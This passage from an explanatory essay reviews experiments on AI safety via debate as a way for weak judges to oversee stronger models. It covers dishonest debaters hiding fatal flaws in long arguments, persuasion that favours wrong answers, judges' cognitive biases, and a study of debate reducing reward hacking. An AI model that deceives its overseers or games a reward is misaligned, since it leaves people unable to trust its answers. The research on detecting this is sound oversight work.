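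This is a serious gap. Suppose a judge asks Asha whether governments would keep her rebate, and she says they might not. Her answer is honest and useful to anyone deciding about the tax, but it weakens her case and could lower her score for sufficiency. She might score higher if she insisted that the rebate was safe, unless the judge found that claim unacceptable. Henselmans and colleagues propose letting the people affected by a decision accept or reject a concession. That would help show which concessions are reasonable, but the score would then depend on who those people are.

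## What do debates with known answers show about judging?

Whether Asha gains by admitting that governments might drop her rebate depends on how judges respond to honest and false answers. Researchers can measure this on questions whose answers they know and the judge doesn't, but not on the fuel tax. Two debaters argue for different answers, the judge chooses one, and the researchers count how often the judge is right.

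The count tests the judging procedure, not any single argument. If debates make judges right much more often, people might use the same procedure on questions that have no answer key. Most of the researchers who run these experiments want to use it to supervise AI systems that know more than the people checking them. Companies train models partly on human ratings, and raters who can't recognise a wrong answer will sometimes reward it.

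### Is a lie harder to defend than to refute?

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed training AI systems by having them debate each other. Two systems state their answers and take turns making short statements, then a person decides which system gave the most true and useful information. The proposal relies on the claim that, in this game, "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If so, training systems to win will also train them to be honest.

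Counting prime numbers shows how this could work. Suppose a debater gives a false figure for the number of primes below a million, and the judge can't count that many. The opponent asks how many are below 500,000 and how many are above. The two answers must add up to the false total, so at least one of them is wrong, and the opponent says which. The debaters then split that half in the same way. After about 20 splits, they are arguing about whether a single number is prime, which the judge can check.

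Irving and colleagues tried a simpler game with pictures of handwritten digits. The judge, a small image-recognition program, couldn't see the picture. An honest debater and a liar each named a digit, then took turns revealing one pixel at a time. The judge identified 59.4% of the digits from six random pixels. When the debaters chose the six pixels, the honest side won 88.9% of the time. This fell to 74.4% when the liar didn't have to name a digit in advance and won whenever the judge guessed wrong, so part of the honest side's advantage came from making the liar commit to one digit.

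The debate about primes works only if the honest debater can tell, at every split, which half contains the lie. Barnes and Christiano had people debate physics questions and reported in *Debate update* (2020) that a dishonest debater could often build a long argument with a fatal error that neither side could locate.

One of Barnes and Christiano's examples uses a large number that is known not to be prime, although nobody can find its factors. The liar says it has no factors below some value X and none above X. The honest debater knows one of these claims is false, but would have to find a factor to say which. Barnes and Christiano think a judge could still decide this case correctly, because the honest side's proof looks much easier than the liar's. They found the physics arguments much harder to tell apart.

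Suppose an argument has 200 steps and one is false. A judge who checks ten at random has a 5% chance of finding the false one. The honest debater can only say that there is probably a mistake somewhere, and a liar can say the same about a sound argument of the same length. Barnes and Christiano conclude that judges may only be able to trust an argument if it is short enough to check for a single flaw, or if its conclusion would still hold despite a few flaws.

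Irving and colleagues' theory allowed the honest debater unlimited computing power, which no real system has. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) introduces rules under which the honest debater can win with a feasible amount of computation, even if a dishonest one uses exponentially more. This is a mathematical result about certain kinds of problem, so experiments are still needed to show how well real judges do.

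### Debates about a story the judge can't read

In early experiments, people debated about a story for one or two turns each, which didn't significantly improve the judge's accuracy. Later debates between strong human debaters did improve it significantly, but debates between copies of GPT-4 didn't.

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, got better results from AI debaters. The debaters could read a science-fiction story, typically about 7,000 tokens long, but the judges could not. Each question had one right answer and one tempting wrong answer. Each debate had three rounds, and each debater could write up to 150 words per round. Debaters could quote the story, software marked the quotations that appeared in it, and judges were told to trust only those.

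For comparison, some judges had a single AI adviser, which argued for the wrong answer half the time. Researchers call this arrangement consultancy. The adviser could write up to 300 words a round, the same total limit as in the debates.

| What the judge had | AI judges correct | Human judges correct |
|---|---|---|
| The question and two answers | 48% | 60% |
| One adviser | 54% | 78% |
| A debate | 76% | 88% |
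| The whole story | 92.5% | About 89% or more (estimate) |

Human judges therefore did almost as well with a debate as people who could read the story. They also had a fair idea of when they were right. They were at least 75% confident in their judgements on 65% of the questions, and 94% of those judgements were correct. But Khan and colleagues had trained 30 recruits and kept only the 21 who agreed best with one another and gave the best explanations.

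Khan and colleagues also made the debaters more persuasive, for example by having one model write up to 16 versions of an argument and another pick the one most likely to convince the judge. This selection didn't require knowing the right answer. The judge was right more often when debaters were more persuasive, but less often when a lone adviser was more persuasive. In a debate, the extra persuasiveness helped the side with the right answer more, while it helped a lone adviser more when the adviser was wrong. This could matter for the persuasion experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, in which each participant heard only one side.

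The verified quotations were probably essential. Khan and colleagues point out that without them, a debater could invent a different story in which the wrong answer was right, and the judge would have no way to tell. Even with them, judges most often chose wrongly because the honest debater had argued weakly, usually by picking poor quotations.

### Does a debate beat answering alone?

Khan and colleagues' judges did not have the story, so the debates may have helped mainly by giving them parts of it. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) examined this in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, using AI judges and nine sets of questions. In three sets, only the debaters could read an article containing the answer. In the other six, which included mathematics, logic and science, the judge had the same information as the debaters but was usually a weaker model.

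Judges did better with a debate than with a single adviser on every type of question. Compared with answering alone, debate clearly helped only when the article was hidden from the judge, and giving the judge the article worked even better. On text questions with nothing hidden, GPT-3.5 did a little better with a debate, and Gemini Pro 1.0 showed no reliable difference. The weakest judge and Gemini Pro 1.5, which was the same model as the debaters, did better alone.

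Beating the adviser is less impressive than it sounds, because the researchers made it argue for the wrong answer half the time. A judge who always believed it would be right on only 50% of questions. Kenton and colleagues therefore also looked at the cases where the adviser argued for the answer it would have chosen itself. In those cases, always believing the adviser would have given the right answer 84% of the time on text questions where nothing was hidden from the judge.

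The remaining 16% are the reason to add an opponent. Judges found a lone adviser about equally convincing whether its choice was right or wrong. When a second model argued against the choice, judges caught many more of the wrong answers but also rejected more of the right ones. Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on how often the adviser is wrong and how much harm a wrong answer does.

### Why critics helped some judges and not others

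In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) let models argue for their own conclusions. A strong model wrote an answer and defended it. A copy of that model, acting as critic, decided whether the answer was right and argued for that view. A weaker model then judged the answer. The comparison had no critic. The tasks were 976 programming problems and 120 grid puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, a reasoning test, and software could check the answers to both.

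The results below use macro-F1, the average of a judge's F1 scores on right and wrong answers, so a judge can't score well by accepting every answer. Elasky and colleagues also read samples of the judges' correct verdicts to see how often a judge had worked through the problem instead of summarising what the debaters wrote.

| Debater and judge | Task | Gain in macro-F1 from debate | Judge did its own checking: no critic | Judge did its own checking: with critic |
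|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 15.7 points | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 14.0 points | 88% | 91% |
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 14.0 points | 99% | 98% |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | Code | 1.4 points (not significant) | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 points (not significant) | 67% | 53% |

In the three pairs that gained, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked what the critic wrote. In the other two pairs, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge did less checking once it had a critique to read.

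Elasky and colleagues give an example of each outcome in their summary, *When does debate help a weak judge?*. One program had to build a tree (a branching diagram) with *n* points, in which the sizes of all the branches added up to a given total. The smallest possible total is 2*n* − 1, but the program only rejected totals below *n*. Without a critic, the judge tried the sample cases and accepted the program. When a critic supplied the correct minimum, the judge tested three points with a total of 3. The minimum for three points is 5, so the program should have rejected that total, and the judge rejected the program.

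In the other example, the critic correctly objected that a program failed when its input was 0. The judge, gpt-oss-20B, misread the code. Its table of checks included a special rule for 0 that the program didn't have, and it dismissed the objection with high confidence.

Adding rebuttals made no measurable difference. In the three pairs that gained, judges who saw only the answer and the critic's opening agreed with judges who saw the full debate 94% to 99% of the time. An input either breaks the program or doesn't, so there is little left to argue about once the critic has named one that does. Kenton and colleagues also found no significant effect when they cut debates from three rounds to one.

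Rebuttals may matter more for other judges. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, which studies debates during training, the second speaker easily swayed a weak judge.

When the first speaker could reply, the weak judge became nearly as accurate as a stronger judge who saw no reply, according to the same 2026 paper.

Elasky and colleagues tested only five pairs, and the three that gained were also the most capable, so general ability could explain part of the difference. The size of the gain is also uncertain, since the larger Qwen pair gained 7.3 points instead of 14 when given simpler instructions. These tasks also don't test Barnes and Christiano's objection very well, because a single failing input can expose a bad program. Elasky and colleagues mention a 2025 proposal, prover-estimator debate, that aims to reduce the risk from flawed arguments that are too complex to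 expose.

Accurate verdicts would still be only part of the case for trusting an AI system trained through debate. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) lists four claims the case would need: the system has become good at debating, being good at debating means it is mostly honest, it stays honest in use, and its users can tolerate some errors. The experiments with known answers are mainly evidence about the second claim.

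### Human judges and contested facts

People often have firm opinions about public controversies, unlike about a science-fiction story they haven't read. For *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 34 people with mainstream views about COVID-19 and 34 sceptics to judge claims from a set of 121. One claim was that homemade cloth masks block the virus less well than surgical ones. The answer key came from scientific papers. Each person gave an answer, went through three rounds with either two GPT-4o debaters or a single GPT-4o adviser, and answered again. The adviser argued for a randomly chosen side.

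| Judges | Correct before and after a debate | Correct before and after one adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |
| Mainstream views | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% |
| Sceptical views | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |

Debate improved accuracy by about 7 points both for people with mainstream views and for sceptics. Rahman and colleagues emphasise that debate's advantage over the adviser was larger for the mainstream group, at 15.2 points compared with a statistically uncertain 4.7 for sceptics, but this is because the adviser made the mainstream group less accurate and the sceptics more accurate. Mainstream judges who started with the right answer kept it only 39.5% of the time when the adviser argued against it.

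Even after a debate, people were wrong about three claims in ten, and they were often too confident. Their Brier score, which is the average squared gap between stated confidence and the result, was 0.231 after a debate and 0.335 after talking to an adviser. Lower is better. Someone who was right 70% of the time and always reported 70% confidence would score

0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21

So the debates didn't teach people which of their own answers to doubt.

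Other human experiments suggest that true positions have only a limited advantage when no opponent argues back. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), language models were equally persuasive for true and false positions when people had little confidence in their first answer. False positions did worse only with people who were already confident in the correct answer. Such confidence protects few people, because people gave only 21% of first answers with at least 90% confidence, and 45% of those were wrong.

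*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) found in a study of 369 people that, even with an opponent, presentation alone moved verdicts by 8.6 percentage points, whichever side was right.

### From known answers to open questions

These results may apply to open questions because the judge's task looks the same. Someone who hasn't read the story, like someone judging Asha and Ben, sees arguments for opposite answers and has to choose without knowing which is right. Some skills should carry over, such as noticing that a debater has avoided an objection, or checking a claim instead of repeating it. A judge who does these things badly on questions with an answer key will probably do them badly on open questions too.

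Questions with answer keys aren't typical of the questions people debate, however. Khan and colleagues needed a reliable key, so they used only questions on which every reader with enough time had chosen the right answer and called it unambiguous. That rule excludes the kind of question that people keep arguing about. The story usually contains a sentence that favours the right answer, and a faulty program fails on some input, but Ben can't quote a sentence that would show the fuel tax shouldn't rise. Elasky and colleagues hope critics can also expose hidden assumptions in research proposals and other open-ended work, though they describe this as a hypothesis that their experiments don't test.

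Parts of an open question may still have decisive evidence. Ben's point about lorry drivers depends on how much fuel they would buy across the border, and a debate with verified sources could help a judge estimate that. Combining the parts is harder. Irving and colleagues' debates follow one line of argument to the end, and a debater can win by refuting a single claim. This suits a proof, which fails if any step fails. The case for a fuel tax rests on several separate reasons, so a judge who learns that Asha was wrong about the border still has to decide how strong the rest of her case is. Irving and colleagues suggest that one debater could summarise all the evidence and let the other challenge any part of the summary. They think this works when the weights of the reasons can simply be added together, but aren't sure that it works in general.

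They also worry that people may reject a good argument because they already believe its conclusion is false. Rahman and colleagues' results are mildly encouraging, since sceptics improved as much as everyone else. But both groups were judging factual claims that scientific papers could settle. Someone who opposes the fuel tax because it falls hardest on rural drivers may accept every fact Asha cites and still oppose the tax.

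Debates about values are the hardest to evaluate. If Ben persuades a judge that fairness to rural drivers matters more than cutting emissions, and she switches from Asha's side to his, no agreed answer would show whether she has become more accurate. Irving and colleagues acknowledge that someone could accept debate for telling cats from dogs in pictures and still doubt that it works for complex moral questions. They suggest choosing a subject on which people's unaided answers tend to be biased and testing whether longer debates reduce the bias. People would first have to agree on what counts as bias, which is easier for some moral questions than for others. Barnes and Christiano asked judges which of two answers was better, rather than whether a claim was true. That avoids some disputes about wording, but judges can still disagree about what makes an answer better.

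Researchers could narrow the gap with questions that fall between questions about a story and moral dilemmas. For example, debaters could argue about what happened to fuel use after a real country raised its tax, with the country's name removed so that neither the judge nor the debaters could remember the result. The evidence would be incomplete and conflicting, as it is in most political arguments, but researchers could compare the verdict with the actual figure.

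In philosophy, expert ratings could serve as the answer key. People with no training in philosophy could rate critiques from Cooper and colleagues' dataset, such as the two about Aunt Dahlia, before and after reading a debate about each one. If the debates helped them see what the experts saw, their ratings would move towards the experts'. But their ratings would also move that way if the debates led them into mistakes the experts share, and we couldn't tell from the ratings which had happened.
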